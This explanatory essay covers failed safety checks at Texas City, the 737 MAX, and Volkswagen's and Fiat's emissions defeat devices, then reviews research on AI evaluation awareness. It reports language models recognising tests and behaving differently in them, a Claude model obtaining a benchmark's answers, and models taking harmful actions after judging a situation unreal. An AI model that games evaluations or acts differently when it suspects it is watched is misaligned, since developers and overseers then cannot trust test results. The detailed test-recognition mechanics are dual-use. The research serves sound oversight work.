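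The transmitter's reading falsely declined because it was calibrated for the wrong liquid. Nobody had updated the transmitter's data sheet since 1975, when the tower was part of a different process, and the technicians who calibrated the instrument did not normally receive the sheet. A correct calibration would have kept the reading near 100%, but the transmitter still could not have distinguished 10 feet of liquid from 158.

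The operator had two reasons to trust the reading. In his experience the level normally dropped as the tower warmed up, so he expected a slow decline. A separate high-level alarm, set at about 7.9 feet, was also silent. The CSB found its internal parts worn, misaligned and binding. The alarm should have sounded during the night, when the previous shift filled the tower past that point, but nobody noticed that it hadn't. The operators did not know what level it was set at.

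One alarm that used the transmitter's reading did work, going off at 3:09 a.m. and staying on until the explosion. Operators disregarded it because they routinely filled the tower past the alarm's threshold during startups, to avoid losing the flow of liquid to the furnace. A glass tube on the side of the tower could have shown whether the liquid was above the transmitter's range, but it had been too dirty to read for years.

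Comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out would have exposed the fault. At 10:10 a.m., 20,000 barrels a day were entering. The outflow meter read 4,100, although the outlet valve was shut and probably nothing was leaving. Even with that false figure, the comparison would have shown about 80% of the incoming liquid staying in the unit. But the two flows appeared on different screens, and the control system did not calculate the difference.

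Checks before the startup should have found several of these faults. Technicians had begun testing the critical alarms the day before, but a supervisor told them there was no time to continue. The supervisor then initialled the checklist to indicate the checks were complete. Maintenance records also contained closed work orders for the silent alarm, although workers told CSB they had never completed the repairs. People, not the equipment, created these false records, and anyone who relied on them would have thought the alarms were in order.

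### The 737 MAX: two sensors and a missing alert

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed 13 minutes after takeoff in October 2018. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after takeoff in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Both involved control software called MCAS. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes it as part of a system that improves the aircraft's handling in pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose, at certain speeds and angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing loses lift, so MCAS pushed the nose down when the measured angle was high.

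The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS flight-control software relied on only one of them. If that sensor gave a falsely high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have, and could do so repeatedly. The FAA (2022) lists the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue in its review of the aircraft and the repeated commands as the second.

Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault. A comparison cannot show which sensor is wrong, but the aircraft can fly without MCAS, so a large disagreement is reason enough to switch the software off, as Boeing's redesigned version does.

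The MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when its sensors disagreed. DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the House committee and its aviation subcommittee, write that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft. According to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*, the alert depended on an optional display indicator. A test on an aircraft with the indicator would therefore have passed, while pilots of an aircraft without it would have seen no alert whether or not the sensors agreed.

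Boeing discovered the defect before the first crash, continued to build aircraft with it, and planned to fix it in a 2020 software update. It did not tell the FAA, the airlines, or the pilots for more than a year.

It is doubtful that a working alert would have changed the outcome. According to DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton (2021), Boeing argued that the defect was not a safety issue. The House Transportation Committee's *DeFazio, Larsen, and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA* quotes a letter in which the FAA's acting head wrote that safety rules did not require the alert, but that it had to work on every aircraft once it was part of the approved design. The three members of Congress said they had raised the matter because of Boeing's lack of accountability, and did not themselves call it a safety issue.

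MCAS's failure to compare the two angle-of-attack sensors was probably a more serious flaw than the missing alert. An alert would have left the pilots to work out what was wrong within minutes, while the software kept acting on a false reading. A comparison in the software could have stopped the commands without the pilots having to act.

### Recurring faults

Staff at other plants besides Three Mile Island could also mistake a command for its result. The control-room screen at Buncefield had a red emergency stop button that was supposed to close the valves on all the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors did not know this, and the contractor never tested the button. At Texas City, operators did check one valve properly before the startup. They sent it commands from the control board while colleagues outside watched and saw that it did not move. The supervisor who received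 their report still signed off all the control valves as tested and working.

Testing only part of the chain was common too. Texas City had another high-level alarm, on the drum that received liquid from the tower's relief valves. Technicians tested it every six months, usually by pushing its float up with a metal rod. This checked the parts above the float, but the rod would have lifted even a leaking float. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid around the float instead, which would have shown whether it floated. After the explosion, investigators found a hole in the float, which was full of liquid, and CSB concluded that the hole had probably formed before the accident. The alarm's failure did not cause the release, but CSB believes a working alarm might have given some people time to get away.

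A partial test can be reasonable. Fully testing the Buncefield switch would have meant raising the floating lid almost to the point of overflow, and using a lever was safer and quicker. But the staff then needed another way to check the lid and the weight, such as an inspection, and the test record should have made clear that the lever test did not cover them.

A test can also leave the system worse off. Suppose technicians test a switch like the one at Buncefield every month and forget to lock the lever after one test in fifty. If an unlocked lever always drops, the switch is disabled for one month in fifty on average, so it has a 2% chance of failing when it is needed. That is only good enough for SIL 1, however reliable the switch's parts are. Weekly tests would not help, because the switch would then be disabled for one week in fifty. Testing more often shortens the time an ordinary hidden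 fault lasts, but it doesn't reduce the total time lost to a fault that the tests themselves cause.

The test log would contain only passes. Someone has to check the lever after the test to find the fault. A design that makes the mistake impossible is better still. After the explosion, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

Operators also accepted readings that should have raised suspicion because they stayed steady despite efforts to change them. Eleven years before the Texas City explosion, another tower in the same unit overflowed. Its level reading rose to 91% and stayed there while operators spent 24 hours trying to lower the level. A blockage at the pumps was trapping liquid in the tower, and large amounts of vapour escaped.

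An alarm for frozen readings would have helped in 1994 and at Buncefield. It would have missed the fault at Texas City in 2005, because that reading declined smoothly. It can also miss an attacker who replays old sensor data, since those readings can move just as naturally. Comparing inflow with outflow and the measured level would have caught all three overfills. This comparison checks the reading against the amount of liquid that must be in the vessel, so a reading can't pass just by changing in a plausible way.

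### How far the cases can be generalised

Accident reports begin with a disaster and work backwards, so they show how a design can fail but not how often it does. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a review of 900 tower malfunctions by Henry Kister, an expert on distillation towers. More problems began at the base of the tower than anywhere else, and half of those involved a high liquid level. This helps engineers decide where to add instruments, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 900 cases without knowing how many similar towers ran without trouble.

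HSE noted in its alert that tanks in Britain and elsewhere had switches like the one at Buncefield, but did not say how many had a dropped lever. Texas City is the closest comparison. In the five years before the startup that ended in the explosion, operators had started the tower 19 times, mostly departing from the written procedures. Bad checks can go years without causing an accident, which helps explain why people keep using them.

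Hindsight also makes the contradictory evidence look clearer than it was. Investigators knew which valve had stuck and which level was false, so they knew which of many readings to compare. The operator at Texas City was also running two other process units and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. The necessary evidence existed, but an ordinary operator may not have recognised it, which is a reason to have the control system compare readings automatically.

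None of the faulty instruments in these cases adapted to the checks on it, so we also can't use these cases to estimate how long a good check would keep working against a system or a maker that does adapt. This limit matters more for systems that can influence their own tests.

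## How did cars recognise emissions tests, and what did regulators change?

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that kept pollution low during official tests and let it rise on the road. Volkswagen acknowledged that some 11 million vehicles worldwide had similar software, according to *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016), a briefing from the research organisation the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT). The laboratories' readings were accurate but showed only how the cars ran during tests.

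### The laboratory test and the cost of clean running

In an official emissions test, a technician drives the car on rollers in a laboratory while instruments measure the exhaust. The technician follows a profile that sets the car's speed for each second. The main American profile, the FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds (about 31 minutes), covers 11 miles and averages 21 mph. The laboratory stays between 68 and 86°F (20 and 30°C), and the car's air conditioning is off.

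Regulators publish the details of the test so that an independent laboratory can repeat it and get a comparable result. Manufacturers therefore also know exactly what will happen to the car, as Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It*, a 2017 study of engine software.

A single sensor reading can be enough to show that a car is not being tested. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines ran on a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide over the limit, and the official test could not detect it because the air conditioning was off. The company paid an $11 million fine and recalled the cars. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines settled with the US government for about a billion dollars in total. The government had accused them of programming engines to save fuel during steady motorway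 driving, which increased emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx). The laboratory test included very little of this kind of driving.

NOx harms the lungs and helps to form smog. Diesel engines produce a lot of it, and each of the usual ways to reduce it costs something:

- Exhaust gas recirculation feeds part of the exhaust back into the engine. This reduces NOx but produces more soot, which fills the particulate filter faster.
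- A NOx trap stores the gas for between 30 and 300 seconds. The engine then has to burn extra fuel for 2 to 10 seconds to clean the trap.
- Selective catalytic reduction sprays a urea solution into the exhaust. It works better than a trap, but it is more complex and someone has to keep refilling the tank.

According to a New York State complaint that Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's particulate filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, while the rules required 120,000. Recirculating less exhaust on the road reduced wear on the filter and saved Volkswagen the cost of replacing filters under warranty.

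### How Volkswagen's software ruled out a test

Contag and colleagues worked out how the software operated by reading the code of the engine computer, along with technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. Bosch built the computer and wrote its software, and each carmaker then set the constants for its own models. The function that mattered had the name "acoustic condition", as if it controlled engine noise. It worked in four steps:

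1. When the engine started, the software checked that the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140°C and that the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Almost any start met these conditions, and the car began in its clean mode.
2. The software then measured the time since the car first exceeded a set speed, and the distance it had covered.
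3. For each stored test profile, it looked up the shortest and longest distance that a car on that test could have covered by then. If the actual distance fell outside this range, the software ruled out that profile for the rest of the drive.
4. Once it had ruled out every profile, it switched the engine to its road mode.

For example, a car that covers ten miles in its first ten minutes cannot be running the FTP-75, which never goes above 56 mph. Other conditions could end the clean mode, such as the engine reaching a certain number of revolutions since the start.

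The software treated every drive as a test until it had evidence otherwise. This suited Volkswagen because staying in clean mode for a few extra minutes on the road wasted only a little fuel, whereas switching to road mode in the laboratory could have lost the car its approval. Test recognition of this kind can therefore be quite crude and still work.

Many parts of the engine software used the result of the test detection. In road mode, they used different settings for how much fuel to inject and how much exhaust to recirculate, and in some versions for the particulate filter and the urea spray. Some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

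Documents from before May 2007 show no time-and-distance profiles in the function, but later versions had five, then seven, then ten. These matched several American tests besides the FTP-75, including one with hard acceleration and one with the air conditioning on. American regulators had added those two tests to cover driving that the FTP-75 left out, but their profiles were also fixed and public, so Volkswagen could store matching ones.

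Some of the later profiles were very broad. One fitted ten different test cycles, so it must also have fitted a good deal of ordinary driving. Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel to help distinguish the two, since a driver on rollers hardly needs to turn it. If the wheel stayed more than 20° off centre for over a second, the software ruled out the three broadest profiles. Contag and colleagues found this check in four versions of the Passat's software, apparently released in December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions.

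### A timer in the Fiat 500X

The Fiat 500X, a small SUV, used the same type of Bosch engine computer, but Contag and colleagues found a timer in its software instead of stored test profiles. The software had two sets of rules for cleaning the NOx trap, labelled "homologation cycle" (homologation is the official approval of a vehicle) and "real driving". The homologation rules could start a cleaning only during the first 1,600 seconds (26 minutes and 40 seconds) after the engine started, which was longer than the European laboratory test of the time, at about 20 minutes. After that, only the real-driving rules applied, and the engine cleaned its trap less often.

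In February 2016, a week before a German environmental group accused the Fiat 500X of exceeding emissions limits, Fiat Chrysler stated that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test or to run emission controls only in the laboratory. That could be literally true of a timer, which ran the cleaner rules at the start of every journey, wherever the car was, and worked because the test was short. Contag and colleagues conclude that the timer still amounts to a defeat device, meaning any design that weakens emission controls in normal use while the vehicle still passes its test. Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged using one when their paper was published. Volkswagen's larger American diesels also relied on a timer, according to the EPA, and it lasted as long as the FTP-75 test.

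A new speed profile of the usual length could expose software that compares a drive with stored tests, but not the Fiat's timer. Running the old profile twice in a row without stopping the engine would expose the timer.

### What the firmware study counted

To find out how widely Volkswagen had used its design, Contag and colleagues wrote a program called CurveDiff. It searches the engine software for pairs of curves that take the same elapsed time as input and set lower and upper limits on the distance driven, then compares those limits with published test cycles. On average it takes less than two minutes per software version, far less than a laboratory test.

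The study's headline result is 406 potential defeat devices in 926 firmware images, which are versions of the engine software for particular models. The detailed results give a slightly different total. The team tried 963 images and successfully analysed 924, of which 44% contained the design. At least one test profile was active in 333 of the 406. In the others, Volkswagen had set every profile so that no drive could match it, which disabled the function but left it in the code. The team also confirmed that the function changed the exhaust recirculation settings in 247 images.

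The 44% figure is a share of the images examined, so it doesn't show how many of Volkswagen's diesels cheated. The images came from the company's repair website and enthusiasts' forums, some models appear many times, and nobody weighted the count by sales. CurveDiff also misses other designs, including the Fiat's timer, because it searches for a pattern that the researchers already knew. They knew it because road measurements had led regulators to Volkswagen.

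### How road measurements exposed the gap

The ICCT commissioned those measurements to show European lawmakers that diesels built for the stricter American limit stayed clean, as Thiruvengadam, one of the engineers involved, recounts in *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga*. Earlier road tests in Europe had found high NOx emissions from diesel cars. The ICCT awarded the work to West Virginia University for about $70,000.

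*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports road tests of three diesel cars. The team fitted each car with a portable emissions measurement system, a set of gas analysers that samples the exhaust while the car is moving. They drove each car on five routes in California: a motorway near Los Angeles, a climb into the nearby hills, and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, also tested two of the cars on rollers.

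The report called the cars A, B and C. West Virginia University's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two with the highest emissions as Volkswagens, and Thiruvengadam named all three. The American limit was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | NOx on rollers (FTP-75) | NOx on the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
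| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.5 times the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.4 times the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | no roller test | at or below the limit, but about 10 times in the hills |

The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as on the rollers. A cold engine could not explain the difference, because the road tests began with the engine warm, which should lower emissions.

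The team also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 kilometres. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, but they stayed below it on flat stretches with the cruise control holding 120 km/h. One short drive on a level motorway would therefore not have revealed the excess.

More laboratory tests would not have exposed the gap, because each one reproduced the conditions the software used to recognise a test. The Air Resources Board ran the FTP-75 twice on the Jetta and three times on the Passat, and the results for each car were close together. That agreement showed only that the test was repeatable.

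American rules required checks on cars already in use, after at least 50,000 miles, but these also took place on rollers. By then, truck engines had to meet limits on the road, but cars did not. The team scanned the diagnostic systems of all three cars for fault codes before testing and found none. Muncrief and colleagues explain that such systems check for failed or worn parts and do not monitor how much NOx a car emits. They registered no fault in the Volkswagens because every part was working as designed.

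A gap between laboratory and road emissions does not prove that anyone cheated. The BMW's result in the hills shows that emissions can rise a lot under demanding conditions, and Thiruvengadam stresses that the university did not find a defeat device and could not have identified one from three cars. Such gaps were already familiar in Europe. The ICCT (2014) published road data for 15 diesel cars a year before the scandal, and nearly all the organisations that supplied its European data belonged to the European Commission's working group on road tests.

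The measurements gave the Air Resources Board a reason to investigate, and it spent more than a year looking for the cause. Thiruvengadam quotes an internal email in which a Volkswagen compliance manager reacted to the university's report: "It should first be decided whether we are honest." Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but its engineers did not admit to the defeat device until September 2015, 16 months after the university submitted the report.

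### What the law prohibits

American law, as Muncrief and colleagues describe it, defines a defeat device in two stages. An auxiliary emission control device is any element of design that senses temperature, speed or some other quantity in order to activate, adjust, delay or deactivate part of the emission controls. It becomes a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The law makes exceptions if the official test substantially includes those conditions, if the device protects the vehicle against damage or accident, if it does no more than is needed to start the engine, or if it is covered by an exception for emergency vehicles. The European Union's 2007 law used nearly the same words but had no exception for emergency vehicles.

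Neither definition mentions recognising a test, so a regulator doesn't have to prove what the software detects, only that it weakens the controls in normal use and that no exception applies. Even a simple timer or temperature threshold can therefore meet the definitions.

In defence of its European cars, Volkswagen's representatives told a British parliamentary committee that European law did not prohibit a car from recognising a test. They also argued that the emission control system consisted of a catalyst and a particulate trap, and did not include exhaust gas recirculation. If that were right, software could legally have switched recirculation off at any time, even though recirculation was the main way these cars limited NOx.

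The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this reading in December 2020, in a case that began in France (C-693/18). It held that exhaust recirculation is part of the emission control system, and that software which improves emission control during approval tests is a defeat device even if the same improvement occasionally happens on the road.

### The engine-protection defence

Other manufacturers relied mainly on the exception for protecting the engine. Recirculating exhaust in cold weather can leave deposits that clog valves and coolers. In *Catching Defeat Devices*, Bernard, German and colleagues (2019) accept that some conditions require a car to switch off its emissions controls, but they argue that manufacturers in Europe stretched the exception to cover routine changes to the controls based on the outside temperature, the engine's temperature at the start, or a timer. American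 regulators had issued detailed guidance on when the exception applied, but European regulators had none and generally accepted the manufacturers' explanations.

The Court's 2020 ruling confined the exception to sudden and exceptional damage that creates a specific hazard while someone is driving. Gradual clogging and wear do not qualify. In July 2022 the Court applied this limit to Volkswagen Group cars in Austria that recirculated exhaust at the full rate only between 15 and 33°C. It held that the exception cannot cover a device that has to operate for most of the year in normal driving, because the exception would then apply more often than the rule.

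The Court's narrow exception seems right for a health check. Almost any reduction in emission control spares some part of the engine, so a broad exception would excuse nearly every defeat device. Under the narrow exception, manufacturers must pay for the sturdier parts or extra maintenance that clean running in cold weather requires.

### Disclosure

A regulator can judge such a defence only if it knows the device exists. Manufacturers seeking US approval must list every auxiliary emission control device, state what it senses and controls, and explain why it is not a defeat device. The EPA can refuse approval if it disagrees. Muncrief and colleagues found no comparable procedure in the European rules then in force. The EU introduced one in 2016, requiring manufacturers to document their basic emission strategy and any auxiliary ones.

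Disclosure helps a manufacturer that wants to know whether a strategy is legal, but it does little to stop one that hides the strategy, because the regulator still depends on the manufacturer's list. Volkswagen sold its cars in the United States under the stricter rule there, and later acknowledged that it had not declared the software in its 3.0-litre diesels. The duty to disclose did make enforcement easier, because leaving a device off the list is itself an offence.

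### Changing the test

Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers who had examined the software, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* (2017) that "dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore." The EPA had already told manufacturers, a week after its notice to Volkswagen, that it might test any car with driving cycles and conditions beyond the standard ones. A manufacturer cannot store the profile of an unannounced test, but a timer would still work unless the new tests also ran longer.

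According to Thompson and colleagues, the European Commission's working group considered two ways to check cars outside the standard cycle: random driving cycles in the laboratory and road tests with portable equipment. The EU chose road tests, but its latest rules still include random cycles as an option for makers that sell fewer than 1,000 cars a year.

Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test. The rules at first allowed NOx emissions on the road to reach 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly because portable instruments are less precise. Later rules cut this to 1.43 and then 1.1 times the limit.

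Bernard and colleagues' measurements of a Mercedes C200, a model that manufacturers' road tests did not yet cover, show how much the change demanded. The car passed its laboratory test with a 15% margin, but it emitted between 2.6 and 7.3 times the laboratory limit on four drives along a route that met the rules of the new road test. Even the lowest of these results was above the first road limit. Diesel models approved since 2017 have generally emitted far less NOx on the road, and many stay below the laboratory limit there too. The road test probably caused much of this improvement, but manufacturers were also fitting better catalysts, and courts and prosecutors were making defeat devices expensive, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

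A road test still covers only a set range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, and a manufacturer can design for those as well. If a drive includes conditions from a wider, extended range, such as colder weather, testers divide the emissions by a fixed factor before comparing them with the limit. Outside the extended range, no road limit applies, only the ban on defeat devices.

Short tests can also miss rare events that raise emissions. On its long trip, the Passat burned the soot out of its particulate filter about once every 756 kilometres, and its exhaust contained 100 to 1,000 times as many particles while it did so. An 80-kilometre test drive would include such an event only about one time in ten.

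The test equipment could also reveal that a car was being tested. The equipment and two people on board added about 300 kilograms to each of the Volkswagens. Contag and colleagues warn that an engine computer can in principle use any available sensor to identify a test.

### The ICCT's seven steps

Bernard and colleagues developed a procedure for deciding whether a gap comes from a defeat device, a fault or ordinary engineering limits:

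1. Select a vehicle.
2. Confirm that its road and laboratory emissions differ and that it is working properly.
3. Fit the measuring equipment.
4. Test it in depth on the road.
5. Test it in depth in the laboratory.
6. Summarise the data.
7. Discuss the results with the manufacturer, and repeat steps if necessary.

The in-depth tests change conditions that should make little difference to emissions. Testers turn on the air conditioning, warm the engine beforehand, cool the laboratory or drive the official profile on an outdoor track. There is little reason for suspicion if emissions stay low, but a rise outside the official conditions may indicate a defeat device. Suspicion is strongest if emissions rise and stay high after testers restore the official conditions, because a physical cause should have disappeared by then. A car with high emissions both in and outside the official conditions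 probably has a fault.

In one test, the researchers drove the C200 around a track 14 times. From the tenth lap, the car used less urea per lap, although the driving conditions and the amount of NOx leaving the engine stayed roughly the same.

The method needs no access to the software, so it can reveal designs that CurveDiff would miss. However, it is slow and produces only a well-founded suspicion. The manufacturer may have an explanation, and a regulator or court still has to decide whether the law allows the strategy.

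### Euro 7 and the car's own monitor

The EU's newest emission rules, Euro 7, supplement occasional tests, which sample a few drives by a few cars, with a monitor that runs in every car. The rules began to apply on 29 November 2026, as Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026) reported that day. For now they cover only newly approved types of cars and vans. They will cover every new car and van from 29 November 2027, except those of small manufacturers, which have until July 2030. Lorries and buses follow in 2028 and 2029.

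The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires cars to have an on-board monitoring system that records NOx and particulate emissions, detects when they reach at least 2.5 times the limit, and warns the driver to have the car repaired. The system must also make its data available through the car's diagnostic port, for example at a roadworthiness inspection, and send data anonymously over the air so that regulators can monitor each type of vehicle. A separate regulation (European Union, 2025) covers the technical details of the monitors and driver warnings.

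The NOx limit for a diesel car is 80 milligrams per kilometre, so the warning threshold is 200. On the road, the Jetta emitted roughly 650 to 1,500 milligrams per kilometre and the Passat 220 to 870, so an accurate monitor would have flagged both. A car that always emitted twice the limit would not trigger the warning, but regulators could still notice it in the transmitted data.

However, the monitor is part of the car, and the manufacturer chooses its sensors and writes its software. A manufacturer that wanted to cheat could alter the reading or the record without needing to recognise a test. Euro 7 calls a defeat device a "manipulation device", and its definition also covers any element of design that manipulates data on sensors, fuel or energy consumption, electric range or battery durability. It also requires that the monitor be impossible to deactivate as long as the car is in use.

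The rules against tampering address a different threat: some owners and garages remove a filter or disable the urea system to save money. Manufacturers must now design the engine computer, pollution controls, odometer and monitors to minimise weaknesses that allow tampering, and must fix any found later. These protections cannot stop a manufacturer from cheating, because it controls them. They may even make cheating harder to find, since Contag and colleagues relied partly on software and documents that enthusiasts had extracted and shared.

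Manufacturers also give the approval authority a signed declaration that their monitoring and anti-tampering measures comply. Those with fewer than 10,000 new cars registered in the EU each year do not have to fit the monitors or the excess-emission warnings.

The best protection against a false monitor is probably a separate analyser at the tailpipe, the equipment that exposed Volkswagen. National authorities must check cars already on the road, and the European Commission and recognised independent testers can too. If a car's monitor records 60 milligrams of NOx per kilometre and the analyser measures 300 on the same drive, either the monitor is faulty or someone has manipulated it. Regulators need to make this comparison on cars and routes that the manufacturer hasn't chosen, and repeat it after software updates, since an update can change the monitor as easily as the engine's controls.

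## Do AI models recognise tests and behave differently in them?

Engineers programmed Volkswagen's cars to recognise emissions tests. A language model, an AI system that reads and produces text, can learn during training to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone programming it to. AI researchers call this evaluation awareness. Developers test how a model behaves before they release it, so a model that acts differently in tests could mislead them much as the cars misled the laboratories.

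People often run three claims together: that a model can tell tests from ordinary use, that it does so without anyone asking, and that it behaves differently as a result. A small calculation shows how they are related. Let h be the share of tests that the model recognises unprompted, and f the share of ordinary conversations that it mistakes for tests. Let r be its rate of harmful behaviour when it takes a situation for a test, and u the rate when it doesn't. Then

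rate in tests = h × r + (1 − h) × u

rate in ordinary use = f × r + (1 − f) × u

and the second minus the first is

gap = (h − f) × (u − r)

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, mistakes 10% of ordinary conversations for tests, and behaves harmfully 1% of the time when it takes a conversation for a test and 5% otherwise. Its rate of harmful behaviour will be 1.8% in tests and 4.6% in ordinary use. The two rates will be equal if the model recognises tests no better than by guessing, or if recognition doesn't change its behaviour. If the model behaves worse when it recognises a test, the tests will overstate the rate in ordinary use.

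In the formula, recognition is the only relevant difference between tests and ordinary use. Real safety tests also tend to use more extreme situations, so a difference in behaviour does not by itself show that the model recognised the test.

### Telling tests from ordinary use

The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that models often can. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a newer benchmark for evaluation awareness in the most capable models available.

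The answers depend partly on the wording of the question. For that reason, *rephrasing reduces eval awareness*, which used this method on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, averaged the results over five wordings. A commenter on the post wondered whether asking about tests at all distorts the answer, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one.

Researchers can look inside a model instead of asking it whether it is being tested. As the model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers adjust the weights until prompts from tests score high and prompts from ordinary use score low, then try the probe on new prompts. They usually measure its success by AUROC, the chance that a random test prompt scores higher than a random ordinary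 one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six open-weight (downloadable) models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. A probe barely above 0.7 still misorders about three in ten pairs of positive and negative examples, so the signal is real but may be very noisy.

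Larger models may have a stronger internal signal of whether they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) probed 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the signal grew with size along a power law. The paper measured the signal as the distance between the AUROC and 0.5. That distance cannot exceed 0.5, so the growth has to level off.

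Comparisons across more sizes within single model families do not support one scaling law for all models. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the trend from small to large models is uneven and sometimes reversed. The signal is also easiest to read in the late layers of the smaller models and the early layers of the larger ones, so a researcher who always probed the late layers could wrongly conclude that the signal is weak in larger models.

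A probe can also succeed by detecting style. Many benchmark questions have neat wording and lettered answer options, while real users make typing errors and leave things out. A probe that picked up only the formatting would separate the two groups well without showing that the model represents anything as a test. This matters less for a health check than for a theory of what models believe, because formatting can still bias a test if the model's behaviour depends on it. Volkswagen's software, for example, had no concept of a test, only limits on time and distance. Probing alone can't show whether a model's behaviour depends on the signal the probe detects.

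### Recognition without a question

A model might correctly classify transcripts as tests or real use when asked, but otherwise never mention that it may be in a test. Evidence that models mention this unprompted comes mainly from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call mentions of a possible test in these steps verbalised awareness.

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) gave harmful requests to three open-weight models without mentioning a test. A second model then searched the reasoning for remarks about being tested, such as that the user might be checking whether the model refuses. It found them in 18% of responses from QwQ, 23% from Qwen3 and 12% from Distill-Qwen. Abdelnabi and Salem use "aware" loosely, to describe what the responses suggest, and do not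 mean anything like human awareness.

More recent models also recognise tests. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the testing organisation Apollo Research found more expressed awareness of being tested in Meta's Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before. Muse Spark's reasoning mentioned Apollo by name. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which a Claude model recognised a web-search benchmark while working on it and obtained the benchmark's answers.

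The rate at which Claude models mention tests has not risen steadily. *Evaluation Awareness*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports a rate about 30% higher than Opus 4.6's. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, and saw no large change in its reasoning about tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. In September, after about 4,100 automated investigations, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reported a rate in line with previous models.

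A model's remarks that it is being tested are evidence that it recognises tests only if it makes them less often in ordinary use, because some models may suspect tests everywhere. Between 36% and 47% of the passages that Abdelnabi and Salem's judge flagged for such awareness came from requests that named a plausible real website. The researchers had written those requests for the experiment too, so the suspicion was correct, even though these cases look like false alarms. A fair count of false alarms would need conversations with real users.

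Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a model recognises 40% of 4,000 test conversations as tests, but also mistakes 1% of ten million ordinary conversations for tests. That gives 1,600 correct identifications and 100,000 false alarms. Because the false-alarm rate is only 1%, it hardly affects the gap between tests and ordinary use, but the false alarms are still dangerous if the model is less careful when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic makes a related measurement of how often a model takes seriously harmful actions after concluding that its situation is not real. Mythos 5.1 did so significantly less often than Mythos 5, and about as often as Opus 5.

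### Reading what the model does not mention

A model's reasoning can leave out things that influence its answer, so if a model rarely mentions being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised a test. Unspoken awareness means that the model's activations indicate a test but its text doesn't mention one.

Anthropic looks for it with a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which produces a short English description of the activations at one token (a word or part of a word). A Claude model with access to the tool reads a transcript alongside these descriptions and looks for places where the two differ. Another Claude model groups the findings into patterns, which people then review.

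In one scenario, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking with a user who had become dependent on it. The model refused to make the user's major decisions and kept directing the user to a therapist and other people. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but one description of the model's activations read "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated", and others also referred to the exchange as something to be scored. The model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a roleplay or a consistency test only briefly, and much later.

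The tool's descriptions may be wrong. A long artificial conversation resembles the graded examples used in training, so the tool may be picking up only that resemblance. The tool is also a trained model, and its output interprets the activations rather than copying them directly. In this example, the model's later remark somewhat supports the interpretation.

Anthropic's September list of patterns cannot show how common unspoken awareness is, because the investigators mostly examined transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and all the activations came from an early version of the model. Counts over whole audits are more useful for estimating this. *Overview*, from the same online summary of the Mythos Preview report, states that in about 29% of audit transcripts the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

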